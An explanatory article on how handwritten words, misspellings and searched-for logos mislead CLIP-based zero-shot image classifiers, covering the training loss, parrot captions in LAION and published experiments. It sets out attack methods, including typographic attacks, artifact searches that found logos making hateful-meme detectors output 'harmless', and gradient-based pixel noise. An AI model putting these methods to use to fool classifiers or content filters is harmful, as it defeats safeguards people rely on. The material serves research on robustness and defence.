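# How unrelated words and brand logos mislead CLIP-based zero-shot image classifiers

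## How does a CLIP classifier choose a class, and how can an added word or logo change its choice?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, or long list of numbers, called an embedding. The text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the web so that a picture and its caption would receive similar embeddings.

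This lets CLIP classify images with almost no extra work. To sort pictures into dogs and cats, a user writes two descriptions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and gives each picture the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's own. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. Changing the classes only requires writing new descriptions. Many systems that write text about images also use CLIP's image encoders to process the images, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes this use as still widespread.

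The embedding of a picture also depends on any writing or logos in it. A handwritten "iPod" label can make the classifier output "iPod" for an apple, and later work produced similar errors with misspelt words and with logos that contain no letters. CLIP otherwise does well, but a small change in the embedding is enough to cause these errors.

### Training and the zero-shot rule

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on batches of image-caption pairs. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of caption $j$. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

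$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Comparing every image with every caption gives an $N \times N$ table whose diagonal holds the true pairs. Each entry then gets multiplied by a number $\alpha$, the logit scale ("logit" is the term for a score before its conversion into a probability). The loss for pair $i$ is

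$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image $i$ matches its own caption much better than it matches the other captions in the batch. The second is small when that caption matches image $i$ much better than it matches the other images. Training adjusts both encoders and $\alpha$ to lower the average of $\ell_i$ over the batch. Radford and colleagues capped $\alpha$ at 100 because training became unstable above that.

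This loss has no term that refers to objects. Encoding anything in an image that helps distinguish its caption from other captions lowers the loss. When a caption repeats words visible in the image (a parrot caption), encoding those words helps.

For classification, the captions give way to a list of $K$ class descriptions, usually from a template such as "a photo of a {label}". With $u$ for the embedding of the new picture $x$ and $w_k$ for the embedding of description $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

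$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \cos(u, w_k)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{\alpha \cos(u, w_m)}}$$

This formula is the softmax, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest value. The text embeddings stay the same for every picture, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes them as static classification weights. A word or logo in the picture can therefore change the choice only by moving $u$. Ambiguous class descriptions can also cause errors, even in pictures with no added word or logo. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. *From What to How* (2025) lists both ambiguous names and text in images among the recurring causes of CLIP's confident errors.

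### A worked example

Take a photograph of a dog, a logit scale of 100 and a list of two classes, "dog" and "iPod". Suppose, for illustration, that the picture has a similarity of 0.25 to the first description and 0.22 to the second. With two classes the softmax depends only on the difference:

$$p(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100(0.25 - 0.22)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

Now someone pastes an artifact into a corner, and the similarities become 0.24 and 0.26:

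$$p(\text{iPod}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100(0.26 - 0.24)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

The similarity to "dog" has barely moved, and the angle between the picture's embedding and "iPod" has only fallen from 77.3 to 74.9 degrees. Yet the answer went from a confident "dog" to a fairly confident "iPod", because the classifier takes the exponential of the scaled similarities. At this scale, every 0.01 of difference between two similarities multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the 0.05 change in that difference shifted the odds by a factor of about 148. An artifact can therefore change the answer by lifting one class slightly above its best rival, without making a dog photograph similar to an iPod in any absolute sense.

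The probabilities also depend on which other classes are on the list. Adding 998 classes, each with a similarity of 0.18 to the clean photograph, lowers the probability of "dog" from 95% to 51%. The photograph's similarity to "dog" is unchanged, but the many small contributions from the new classes add up. For the doctored photograph, adding one better-fitting description, such as "a photo of a dog with a logo in the corner" with a similarity of 0.28, lowers the probability of "iPod" from 88% to 12%.

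A CLIP probability measures how well a description fits an image compared with the other descriptions offered, and a reader who takes it for the chance that the description is true will often be misled. The blog AI Weirdness erased the sheep from a photograph of Scotland and offered CLIP five captions. CLIP gave "mountains" 89% and still gave "sheep" 6%, because the percentages had to total 100% whether or not any caption was right. Radford and colleagues found a more serious case. With their original class list, CLIP put 35.0% of pictures of children aged 3 to 9 into crime-related or non-human categories. Adding the class "child" reduced the figure to 4.3%.

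### The apple and the iPod

The best-known demonstration is in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of the units inside CLIP's image encoder that Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published on 4 March 2021. According to its list of contributions, Alec Radford had noticed that CLIP was learning to read and proposed attacks with text, and Chelsea Voss carried them out. The team put wrong labels on household objects. When they taped a paper label reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, the zero-shot classifier's output changed from the apple variety to "iPod". Gizmodo reported at the time that the model's confidence was higher in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one.

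OpenAI called these "typographic attacks" and said they need "no more technology than pen and paper". In another example from its post, the model classified an image of a dog as a piggy bank when the string "$$$" was added, even though that string doesn't name a class.

In a larger test, Goh and colleagues used a program to write a word eight times, always at the same places, on pictures from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. With "iPod" written on it, a picture of a meerkat was classified as an iPod with 95.5% probability. A picture of a chihuahua initially got only 17.5% for its correct class, because ImageNet contains many dog breeds and the probability was split among several of them. With "pizza" written on the picture, "pizza" got 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. The most successful words moved 97% of test pictures to the intended class while changing about 7% of the pixels.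 The article's tabulated success rates come from a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's image features with ImageNet labels, so they are better evidence about the image encoder than about the zero-shot rule.

Rohin Shah objected early on, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, to the suggestion that CLIP had made an elementary mistake with the apple. Shah argued that the classifier had to complete a caption with a single name from a fixed list, and that the embedding might well contain both the apple and the paper. Shah later reported that better prompts had removed many of these errors, as one would expect if the embedding contained both, so the objection is probably right about the encoder. It is less useful to people who rely on the classifier, because their lists of classes rarely include an apple with a misleading note on it.

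Later models also have this problem. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which such text reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

### Four kinds of artifact

In the apple's case the attacker wrote down the name of the class that was meant to win. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, asked what else would work, and searched a large collection of web images for candidates. An artifact, in this sense, is any word, logo or other graphic in a picture that does not belong to the object or scene. Their work suggests four kinds:

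- Class-matching text spells out a candidate class, like "senior" on a photograph of a young person when "senior" is on the list.
- Non-matching text does not exactly spell any candidate class. "Senors" is an example, and it too pushes faces toward "senior".
- A logo with text combines a graphic with letters. One that reads "Japan Cloud" pushes photographs from other countries toward "Japan".
- A symbol-only logo has no letters. Certain medical symbols push faces toward "senior".

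A typographic attack normally uses the first kind, and the attacker knows in advance what to write. The other three require trying many candidates and keeping those that work. Qraitem and colleagues call attacks made this way artifact attacks. In their measurements, all the kinds they searched for raised the average confidence in the target class, the wrong class that the attacker wants the classifier to choose. Text raised it most and symbol-only logos least.

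The list of classes determines whether a written word matches a class, as well as the probabilities. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) built a test around this in *Language-Biased Image Classification*. They wrote specific words, such as "dog", and words for broad categories on the same photographs, then had CLIP choose from a list of specific classes or a list of broad ones. "Dog" matches a class only in the specific list.

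"Non-matching" text can still be related to the class, because Qraitem and colleagues removed only text that exactly matched a class name. What remained includes misspellings, words like "retirement" for "senior", and a logo that contains the whole word "Japan". The symbol-only logos also often share a colour or theme with the class, such as the red-and-white designs found for "Japan". Most people could guess why such artifacts work. Cases that nobody could explain are rarer and more interesting, but a high success rate for non-matching text as a group is weak evidence about them.

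### How this differs from pixel noise

All four kinds differ from the older way of misleading an image classifier, which is to add noise computed from the model itself. Fort, in *Pixels still beat text* (2021), did this to CLIP within days of OpenAI's post. The method starts with the probability $p(c^* \mid x)$ of the target class $c^*$, finds out how that probability would respond to a change in each pixel (the gradient), and takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises it:

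$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p(c^* \mid x)$$

After typically fewer than 100 such steps the class flips, while a person can hardly see a difference.

Fort then tested whether noise could override written words. Handwritten stickers with the name of the correct class raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Noise could still make CLIP choose another class for the pictures with stickers, but it often failed when Fort confined it to the sticker. When Fort moved a sticker with such noise onto other pictures, CLIP chose the class of the real object over both the class written on the sticker and the one the noise was made to produce. Only a couple of examples of this last test have been published, but they are consistent with the general finding that noise is tailored to one image.

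Added words and logos, by contrast, are visible to everyone. The attacker doesn't need access to the inside of the model, only the ability to submit pictures and see how it classifies them. One artifact can also work on many pictures, and the search by Qraitem and colleagues selects for this. It pastes each candidate at random positions onto images from other classes, then ranks it by the share of those images that the model assigns to the target class. An artifact that ranks high must exploit some fairly general behavior of the encoder.

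### What makes an association spurious

That something is a learned link between a feature and a class, and the link can be perfectly sensible. Suppose CLIP has come to associate the Apple logo with iPods. In a product catalogue this is useful knowledge. If the logo appears in 60% of the iPod pictures and 2% of the others, then finding it multiplies the odds of an iPod by

$$\frac{P(\text{logo} \mid \text{iPod})}{P(\text{logo} \mid \text{other})} = \frac{0.60}{0.02} = 30$$

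If someone pastes the logo onto photographs regardless of what they show, including dogs, the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, and the logo carries no information about the class. The encoder has not changed, so it will still shift the embedding toward "iPod". An association is spurious when a model has learned it but it does not hold for the task at hand.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe the same idea in terms of training data, where an attribute occurs with more than one class and a model that uses it to predict one class gets the others wrong. Training encourages this whenever the attribute is easier to learn than the object, because relying on either one lowers the average loss. Statisticians would call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, regardless of the task. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames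 of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Of the 287 papers they reviewed, 12 did. The rest judged a correlation by what the model was for, most often by whether the correlation would hold on new data or was relevant to the task. One of their examples is the ImageNet class "tench", a fish. A picture in that class may show an angler holding the catch, and the angler counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has a class for the fish and none for anglers.

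A person therefore has to decide which associations count as errors. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of logos alone, searched for logos that push pictures toward "traffic light". The search could return the emblem of a migrant-education programme, but also a logo that depicts a traffic light. The second is not an error, so one of the researchers checked the top 50 by hand and removed such cases, which took less than two minutes per task. The classifier's output could not be used to separate the two kinds of logo, since both raise the probability of "traffic light".

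## How does training on web images and captions tie words and brands to unrelated classes?

CLIP's training favors any feature that helps match a picture to its caption. Printed words are very useful for this because many web captions repeat the words printed in the picture. Researchers have tested this explanation for printed words by changing the training data and retraining. The explanation for logos is still mostly inferred.

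### Why the loss rewards reading

LAION-2B is an open collection of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web. One of its captions is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", and the first four words are printed in the picture. Suppose a training batch contains this pair and 99 other pictures of mugs, each with a different slogan. An image encoder that recognises mugs but can't read can rule out captions about dogs and cars, but it has to spread its probability evenly over the 100 mug captions, which gives a loss of $-\ln(1/100) \approx 4.6$ for this pair. An encoder that reads the slogan can bring the loss close to 0.

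The derivatives of the loss show the same thing. Let $p_{ij}$ be the softmax probability that image $i$ belongs with caption $j$. For the half of the loss that compares one image with all the captions,

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{\alpha}{2}(1 - p_{ii}), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,p_{ij} \quad (j \neq i)$$

Training moves against these derivatives, so it raises the similarity to the true caption while $p_{ii}$ is below 1 and lowers the similarity to each wrong caption in proportion to the probability that caption still gets. For the encoder that can't read, almost all of the probability on wrong captions goes to the other 99 mug captions, and the slogan is the easiest way to tell them apart. Once the encoder can read the slogan, $p_{ii}$ is near 1 and the derivatives are near 0, so training on this pair does little to teach it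 anything else, such as what frosted glass looks like.

A brand logo can help in the same way. Another LAION caption describes a licence plate frame and starts with the name of the Denver Broncos, an American football team. An encoder that recognises the team's logo can narrow the batch down to captions that name the team, even if it can't read the name. But those captions also mention licence plates, jerseys and mugs, so the logo becomes evidence for these words too. If most captions about a brand mention one product, recognising the logo helps predict the product's name, even in pictures where the product is hard to see.

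The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a general form of this. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the average loss and $I(u; v)$ for the mutual information between image and caption embeddings (how much one of them tells about the other),

$$I(u; v) \geq \log N - \mathcal{L}$$

Lowering the loss raises this guaranteed minimum, whatever the shared information is about.

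Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested this with meaningless marks. They gave each picture in two standard caption datasets its own number, pasted the number onto the picture as handwritten digits and added it to the end of the caption. They then trained CLIP further on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, on them from scratch. With the numbers present at test time, both models matched pictures and captions perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than before the extra training.

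In the control experiments, CLIP's results did not fall when the numbers appeared only in the pictures or only in the captions. Adding the same number to every pair also had no effect. So to lower CLIP's results, a mark has to have some counterpart in the caption and distinguish one pair from another. The main experiment is extreme because every pair contained a perfect cue. On the web, only some pairs contain the cue, and how much a model learns from it depends on how many do.

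### How often captions repeat the words in the picture

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) counted the images in LAION-2B whose captions repeat text visible in the image. Lin and colleagues ran a program that finds and reads text on 1.985 billion images and compared its output with the captions. Text appeared in 1.084 billion images, or 54.6%. Of these, 664 million had a caption that repeated at least one visible word, which is about 61% of the images with text and a third of all images. The paper's introduction instead gives a figure of over 90%, which its own counts do not support.

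The 61% is only a rough measure of parroting. The published procedure counts any shared word, so a book cover and its caption can match on "the" or "by". It also misses words that the program misread. Counting near-matches too raises the share of all caption words that appear in the pictures from 15% to 30%.

A much smaller count by hand gives a similar picture. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by what connected the image to its caption:

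| What the image contains | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Matching objects, no text | 46.7% |
| Matching objects and unrelated text, such as a website's name | 9.8% |
| Matching objects and matching text | 19.1% |
| Matching text only, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
| Nothing that matches the caption | 3.7% |

In about 40% of the pairs, therefore, text in the image matched the caption, and in half of those nothing else in the image did. An encoder can lower its loss on that half only by reading the text. Pairs with unrelated text should have the opposite effect, since ignoring the text doesn't raise the loss, but they are only a quarter as common as pairs with matching text.

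### How filtering by CLIP score favours such pairs

Pairs like these are common partly because of how LAION filtered its data. Many captions on the web have nothing to do with their images, so LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the similarity between each image and its caption (the CLIP score) and, for LAION-2B, dropped pairs that scored below 0.28. Because CLIP could already read text in images, it scored a pair higher when the text in the image matched the caption.

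Lin and colleagues measured how much. They erased text from the images, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and scored the images again. As a control, they erased regions of the same shapes as text in other images. Their mean scores were:

| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| With text, random regions erased | 0.326 |
| With text, all text erased | 0.297 |
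| With text, only the words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |

Erasing the text lowered the image-caption similarity score by 0.029 more than erasing random regions did. At a logit scale of 100, a drop of that size relative to a rival description divides the odds of the caption being chosen over it by about 17. Erasing only the words that the caption repeats caused nearly all of the drop, so text raises the score mostly by matching the caption, not merely by being present. Erasing the text raised the score in some images where the text, such as a watermark, had nothing to do with the caption.

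Selection probably explains part of the fall, since some of these pairs passed the 0.28 cut only because of their text and were bound to score lower without it. But the effect also appears in Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a smaller dataset filtered with rules rather than CLIP. Erasing all text there lowered the dataset's mean score from 0.302 to 0.291. Only 37% of the images contain text, so the fall averages about 0.03 per image with text. *TikZero* (2025), a study of models that draw scientific figures from captions, found a similar effect after scrambling the letters of all visible words. Models that tend to copy words from the caption kept 34% to 51% of their CLIP score, compared with 61% to 78% for most of the others.

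Filtering by score can favor pictures that have their captions printed on them. Suppose two pictures show their subject equally well and would score 0.26 on that alone, but one also has its caption printed on it, which adds 0.03. If the cutoff falls between 0.26 and 0.29, the filter keeps the picture with the printed caption and drops the other. The filtered dataset then contains a larger share of parrot captions than the web does, and if a model trained on it is used to filter the next dataset, the same thing can happen again.

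Filtering LAION-2B probably strengthened the response to printed text in models trained on it, but nobody has compared the dataset with the pairs its filter removed to measure by how much. In LAION-2B, 15% of caption words are visible in the picture, compared with 6% in CC12M. OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, also responds more strongly to text than OpenAI's CLIP does. When Lin and colleagues printed single words on blank backgrounds, the mean similarity between the picture and the word was 0.368 for OpenCLIP and 0.317 for CLIP. However, the two models differ in the amount of training data as well as in how it was chosen. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from DataComp scored 0.338, so a model can learn to read from unfiltered web data.

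Filtering more strictly by the same CLIP score does not help. Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image encoder on 64 million LAION pairs and got 26.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Training on only the half with the highest CLIP scores gave 25.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.5% when they hid the text in each image before scoring, kept the top-scoring half and trained on the original images.

Lin and colleagues found an even clearer conflict between CLIP score and data quality. They grouped image-caption pairs by how much the score fell when they removed the text from the image. In the group where it fell by at least 0.3, the average CLIP score was 0.376, and a ResNet-50 trained on three million of these pairs reached 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. In the group where the score rose, the average was 0.319, but the resulting model reached 18.1%.

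### What happens when the training data changes

These experiments are part of a larger set in which Lin and colleagues trained models from scratch on different parts of LAION-2B, keeping the sample size and training settings fixed. The table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B.

| Training pairs | ResNet-50, 3 million | ViT-B, 3 million | ResNet-50, 12 million | ViT-B, 12 million |
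|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 13.1% | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| No image contains text | 22.8% | 16.2% | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Every image contains text | 7.1% | 5.2% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Every image contains text, but no caption repeats any of it | 19.3% | 13.2% | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Every word of the caption is visible in the image | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The models in the fourth row were trained only on images that contained text, and they did about as well as the models trained on a random sample. Text in images does little harm when the captions don't repeat it. This agrees with the experiment by Bleeker and colleagues, where numbers that appeared only in the images did not hurt CLIP.

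The very low ImageNet accuracy in the last row may reflect a lack of objects in the training images, whether or not the model also learned to read. When every word of a caption is visible in the image, the image is often a poster or a book cover, so the training images may have included very few dogs, for example. The test with words on blank backgrounds measures reading more directly. In a parallel experiment on CC12M, a ResNet-50 trained only on images with text scored 0.220 on this test, compared with 0.186 for one trained on a random sample and 0.121 for one trained on images without text. Further raising the share of caption words repeated in the image brought no gain, possibly because the captions with the most repetition are short.

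*Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple, 2023) tested whether parrot captions make a classifier easier to mislead, which the evidence above doesn't show. The team worked on a much larger scale, starting with 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, and found text in about 40% of the images. They trained one model on all the pairs and another, for the same number of steps, on the 0.7 billion pairs whose images had no text. They then wrote on each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images the name of the class that CLIP most often confuses with the correct one.

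| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet with a wrong class name added |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| All 1.1 billion pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |

The wrong name lowered the first model's accuracy by 33 percentage points, but lowered that of the model trained without text by only 2. The smaller amount of data can't explain this difference, because the random sample was the same size. This is the best evidence that typographic attacks depend on text in the training images, because a single change to the data removed nearly all of the effect. The result held for a larger encoder, whose accuracy under attack rose from 41.5% to 74.6%. Blurring the text was much less effective, and Cao and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that blurring keeps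 the pairs whose captions repeat the text, so the model can still learn to read from any words the detector missed.

Cao and colleagues removed both images with parrot captions and other images with text, so their experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Lin and colleagues did separate them, but mainly tested general accuracy and reading. Together, the two studies make a strong case that parrot captions cause CLIP's sensitivity to class-matching text. They provide less evidence about non-matching text, which neither study tested systematically.

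Lin and colleagues also trained a CLIP model as a practical alternative to the released ones. They removed every LAION-2B image in which they detected text, then dropped pairs with CLIP scores below 0.3, unattractive images and duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. The resulting model scored 0.163 on words against blank backgrounds, about half of what OpenAI's model scored. But its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model and 66.6% for OpenCLIP. Its average over 38 benchmarks was 44.3%, compared with 52.5% for OpenAI's model and 56.5% for OpenCLIP. Most of this gap probably comes from the size of the dataset, since OpenAI's model had about four times as many pairs and OpenCLIP almost twenty times as many. In the Apple experiment, which controlled for dataset size, removing images with text improved ordinary accuracy.

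Removing text from training images hurts performance on tasks that involve reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that captions images and answers questions about them, on three million image-caption pairs with text in the images and on three million without. Training with text lowered its accuracy on questions about ordinary photographs from 71.2% to 68.9% and raised it on questions about text in images from 13.7% to 19.1%. Its captioning score more than doubled, from 41.5 to 92.1, on a test where the text matters, but fell from 116.2 to 108.9 on ordinary photographs. Training on the pairs whose CLIP scores depended most heavily on text produced a model that was worse at visual tasks and no better at reading tasks than models trained on some less extreme mixtures.

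Discarding every image with text also throws away useful training data. In a smaller experiment, Maini and colleagues found that images where both the object and the text matched the caption were nearly as useful for training as images with a matching object and no text. Images where only the text matched did as much harm as images paired with the wrong caption.

### Measuring how strongly a brand and a class go together

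Reading explains why "iPod" on an apple produces the answer "iPod". To explain why a brand could push a picture toward a class it doesn't name, one needs a measure of how often the two occur together. The usual one is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{pmi}(a, b) = \ln \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent. PMI is positive when they occur together more often than chance predicts, negative when less often, and 0 when exactly as often.

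Take a million image-caption pairs. A brand appears in 1,000 of them, a class word in 10,000, and both in 200. By chance they would meet in $1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 10$ pairs, so

$$\text{pmi} = \ln \frac{200}{10} = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$$

The probability of the class word rises from 1% to 20% when the brand is present. The class word is still absent from 800 of the brand's 1,000 pairs, and 98% of the pairs with the class word do not contain the brand. A strong association by this measure can therefore be a poor guide to what a picture shows.

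PMI also has a direct connection to CLIP's training. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a known result about CLIP's loss in the limit of very large batches. The loss is lowest when the scaled similarity between image $x$ and caption $y$ equals their PMI plus a constant:

$$\alpha\, s(x, y) = \ln \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} + \text{constant}$$

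The best rule for picking an image's true caption out of a random batch weights each caption in proportion to how many times more likely it is with that image than in general. The softmax exponentiates scores to get these weights, so the best score is the logarithm of that ratio.

This puts the invented brand on the same scale as the earlier dog photograph, where "dog" led "iPod" by 3 after scaling. If the class word in the count above is "iPod", and the encoder simply adds the logo's effect to that of the rest of the picture, pasting in the logo raises the "iPod" score by 3.0 and produces a tie. If the brand's captions also mention dogs only a fifth as often as chance predicts, the "dog" score falls by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, and "iPod" wins with a probability of about 83%. A real encoder won't follow these sums exactly, because it never reaches the lowest possible loss and a cosine between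 two vectors can't reproduce every pattern of co-occurrence. But the sums show that a brand can change the answer even if no caption describes it as an iPod.

### Does co-occurrence affect what CLIP recognises?

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested how well PMI predicts CLIP's errors. They took 21,718 words that each appeared more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, and counted how often pairs of these words appeared in the same caption. They then chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named an ImageNet class and the other named something else. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator turned the caption into a picture. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then had to name the ImageNet class in each picture.

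Accuracy rose steadily with the PMI of the two words ($r = 0.97$), and with the average PMI over all the word pairs in the caption ($r = 0.99$). Single answers are either right or wrong, so correlations this high can only describe averages over groups of pictures, and we can tell little from them about how much any one answer depends on co-occurrence. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI for the chosen pair than on the 5% with the lowest. The difference was 18 points when PMI was averaged over the caption. Larger encoders reduced the difference for the chosen pair only slightly, from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest.

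In the part of their study most similar to adding a logo, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of a second object, covering at most a tenth of the image, at a random place on real ImageNet photographs. CLIP's accuracy was lower when the pasted object rarely appeared with the photograph's class in captions ($r = 0.75$), with a difference of 10 points between the extremes. Further training on images with pasted objects cut this difference to 1 point but had little effect on the correlation in the generated pictures.

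*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to CLIP. It concludes that CLIP learns to represent objects independently, even though many of them usually appear together in training. The researchers tested models on real photographs whose combination of objects had never occurred in the training data, although each object had. Finding the right photograph for a caption worked about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones, while finding the right caption for a photograph was slightly harder. How often each individual object had appeared in training predicted both results well.

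The two results can both be true. In the retrieval test, the caption mentions several objects and a model gets credit if the right match is among its first ten, so an encoder that represents every object will do well. In the classification test, the model must choose one label, and the second object is only a distraction. The encoder could represent a dog and a pasted object separately, yet the model could still fail to choose "dog" because the pasted object shifts the scores slightly. Rohin Shah made the same point about the apple.

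Neither study settles much about logos. Qu and Xie used caption words as a stand-in for what the pictures showed, which misses any logo the caption doesn't mention. Wiedemer and colleagues counted only tangible objects. Qu and Xie also measured how much accuracy on the correct class drops when an object appears with something unusual, whereas an attacker using a logo wants to raise the score of one particular wrong class.

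### The evidence for logos is weaker

In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues proposed that logos mislead the classifier because they co-occur with the target class, and in their 2025 study they pointed to the amount of branding in web data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study counted which captions the logos had appeared with. The examples suggest more than one cause.

The search in *SLANT* kept returning the Apple logo for the class "iPod". Product pages and their captions are an obvious source of that link. For "traffic light", the search returned emblems in the colours of a traffic light. An encoder could make this link even if no such emblem appeared with the words in training, because it could learn the colours from photographs of real traffic lights and respond to them anywhere. The same explanation may apply to the brown logos that the later search found for "brown hair".

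Logos also made several hateful-meme detectors label memes "harmless", and Qraitem and colleagues saw no clear connection in meaning between the logos and that label. These cases look like the best candidates for a hidden link in CLIP's training captions. But the detectors had extra layers on top of CLIP that were trained on memes, so the link could come from the memes instead.

In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues tested about 87,000 logos and kept the ones that worked best. With that many candidates, a few are likely to push the classifier toward almost any class through some accident of colour or shape, which makes it harder to identify why the selected logos work. Randomly chosen logos had little effect, which confirms that the selected ones are unusual but doesn't explain why.

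No published study appears to have traced a misleading logo back to its captions in CLIP's training data. The closest case is a Chinese watermark that biases predictions towards the class "carton", but that link is known from ImageNet's labelled pictures. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) offers some causal evidence about marks in general. The researchers added watermarks to medical training images so that they matched particular diagnoses. A model with CLIP-style training learned to use the watermarks, and its performance fell sharply when they were matched to the wrong diagnosis. An ordinary image classifier relied on them far more, scoring 0.992 with helpful watermarks and 0.012 with misleading ones, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. However, the researchers had made the association strong on purpose, and both models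 received further training on the diagnoses before the test.

Someone could run a similar experiment with real logos. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but LAION's data and models trained on it are open. The experimenter would search the images for one misleading logo, use the captions to compute its PMI with the target class, remove the pairs that contain both, and retrain the model. If the logo no longer misled the model, its captions would be the cause. If it misled the model as often as before, a shared colour or shape would be the likelier explanation.

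## Can a word change the answer when it names none of the classes?

A word can change CLIP's answer without naming any of the classes. In 2021 the string "$$$" made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, and later experiments produced similar errors with misspellings, synonyms and words such as "katsu", which makes CLIP more likely to label a photograph "Japan". These words probably work in different ways. CLIP may match some to a class by their letters and others by their meaning, and some answers change only because there is writing across the picture.

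### The dollar signs and the piggy bank

OpenAI attributed the dog's misclassification to a neuron in the image encoder that it called the finance neuron. The neuron responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and according to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, it also responds to the words "price" and "cheap". Dollar signs on a picture of a dog activate the neuron, which raises the score for "piggy bank".

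With the apple, CLIP could have matched the letters on the paper to those in the class name "iPod". Matching letters can't explain why dollar signs lead to the answer "piggy bank". The linear classifier behind the team's success rates never received the class names as text, so dollar signs and piggy banks must share some image features. Part of the link could come from ImageNet, if its photographs of piggy banks often show dollar signs. But the neuron already responded to both before anyone fitted the classifier.

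On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, "$$$" changed the answer to "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time, "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, and "trash" changed it to "waste container" 95.4% of the time. The word "shark", which is part of the class name "great white shark", succeeded only 62.2% of the time, so an associated word can change the answer more often than part of the class name does. The team found "$$$", "meow" and "trash" by looking for neurons that respond to particular text, so their success rates are weak evidence about ordinary words.

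### 41,100 pictures with words on them

Lemesle and colleagues tested more ordinary vocabulary. They wrote each of 150 words in red letters across the middle of each of 274 photographs, making 41,100 pictures. Twelve of the words were broad, such as "animal", and 138 were specific, such as "dog". A CLIP model with a small image encoder (ViT-B/32) then classified every picture twice, once with the broad words as its list of classes and once with the specific words. The researchers counted how often adding a word to a photograph changed the model's answer, and checked whether the new answer fitted the word, as "animal" fits "dog".

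| Word in the picture | Classes on offer | Answers that changed | Changed answers that fitted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Specific | Specific | 74.0% | 93.5% |
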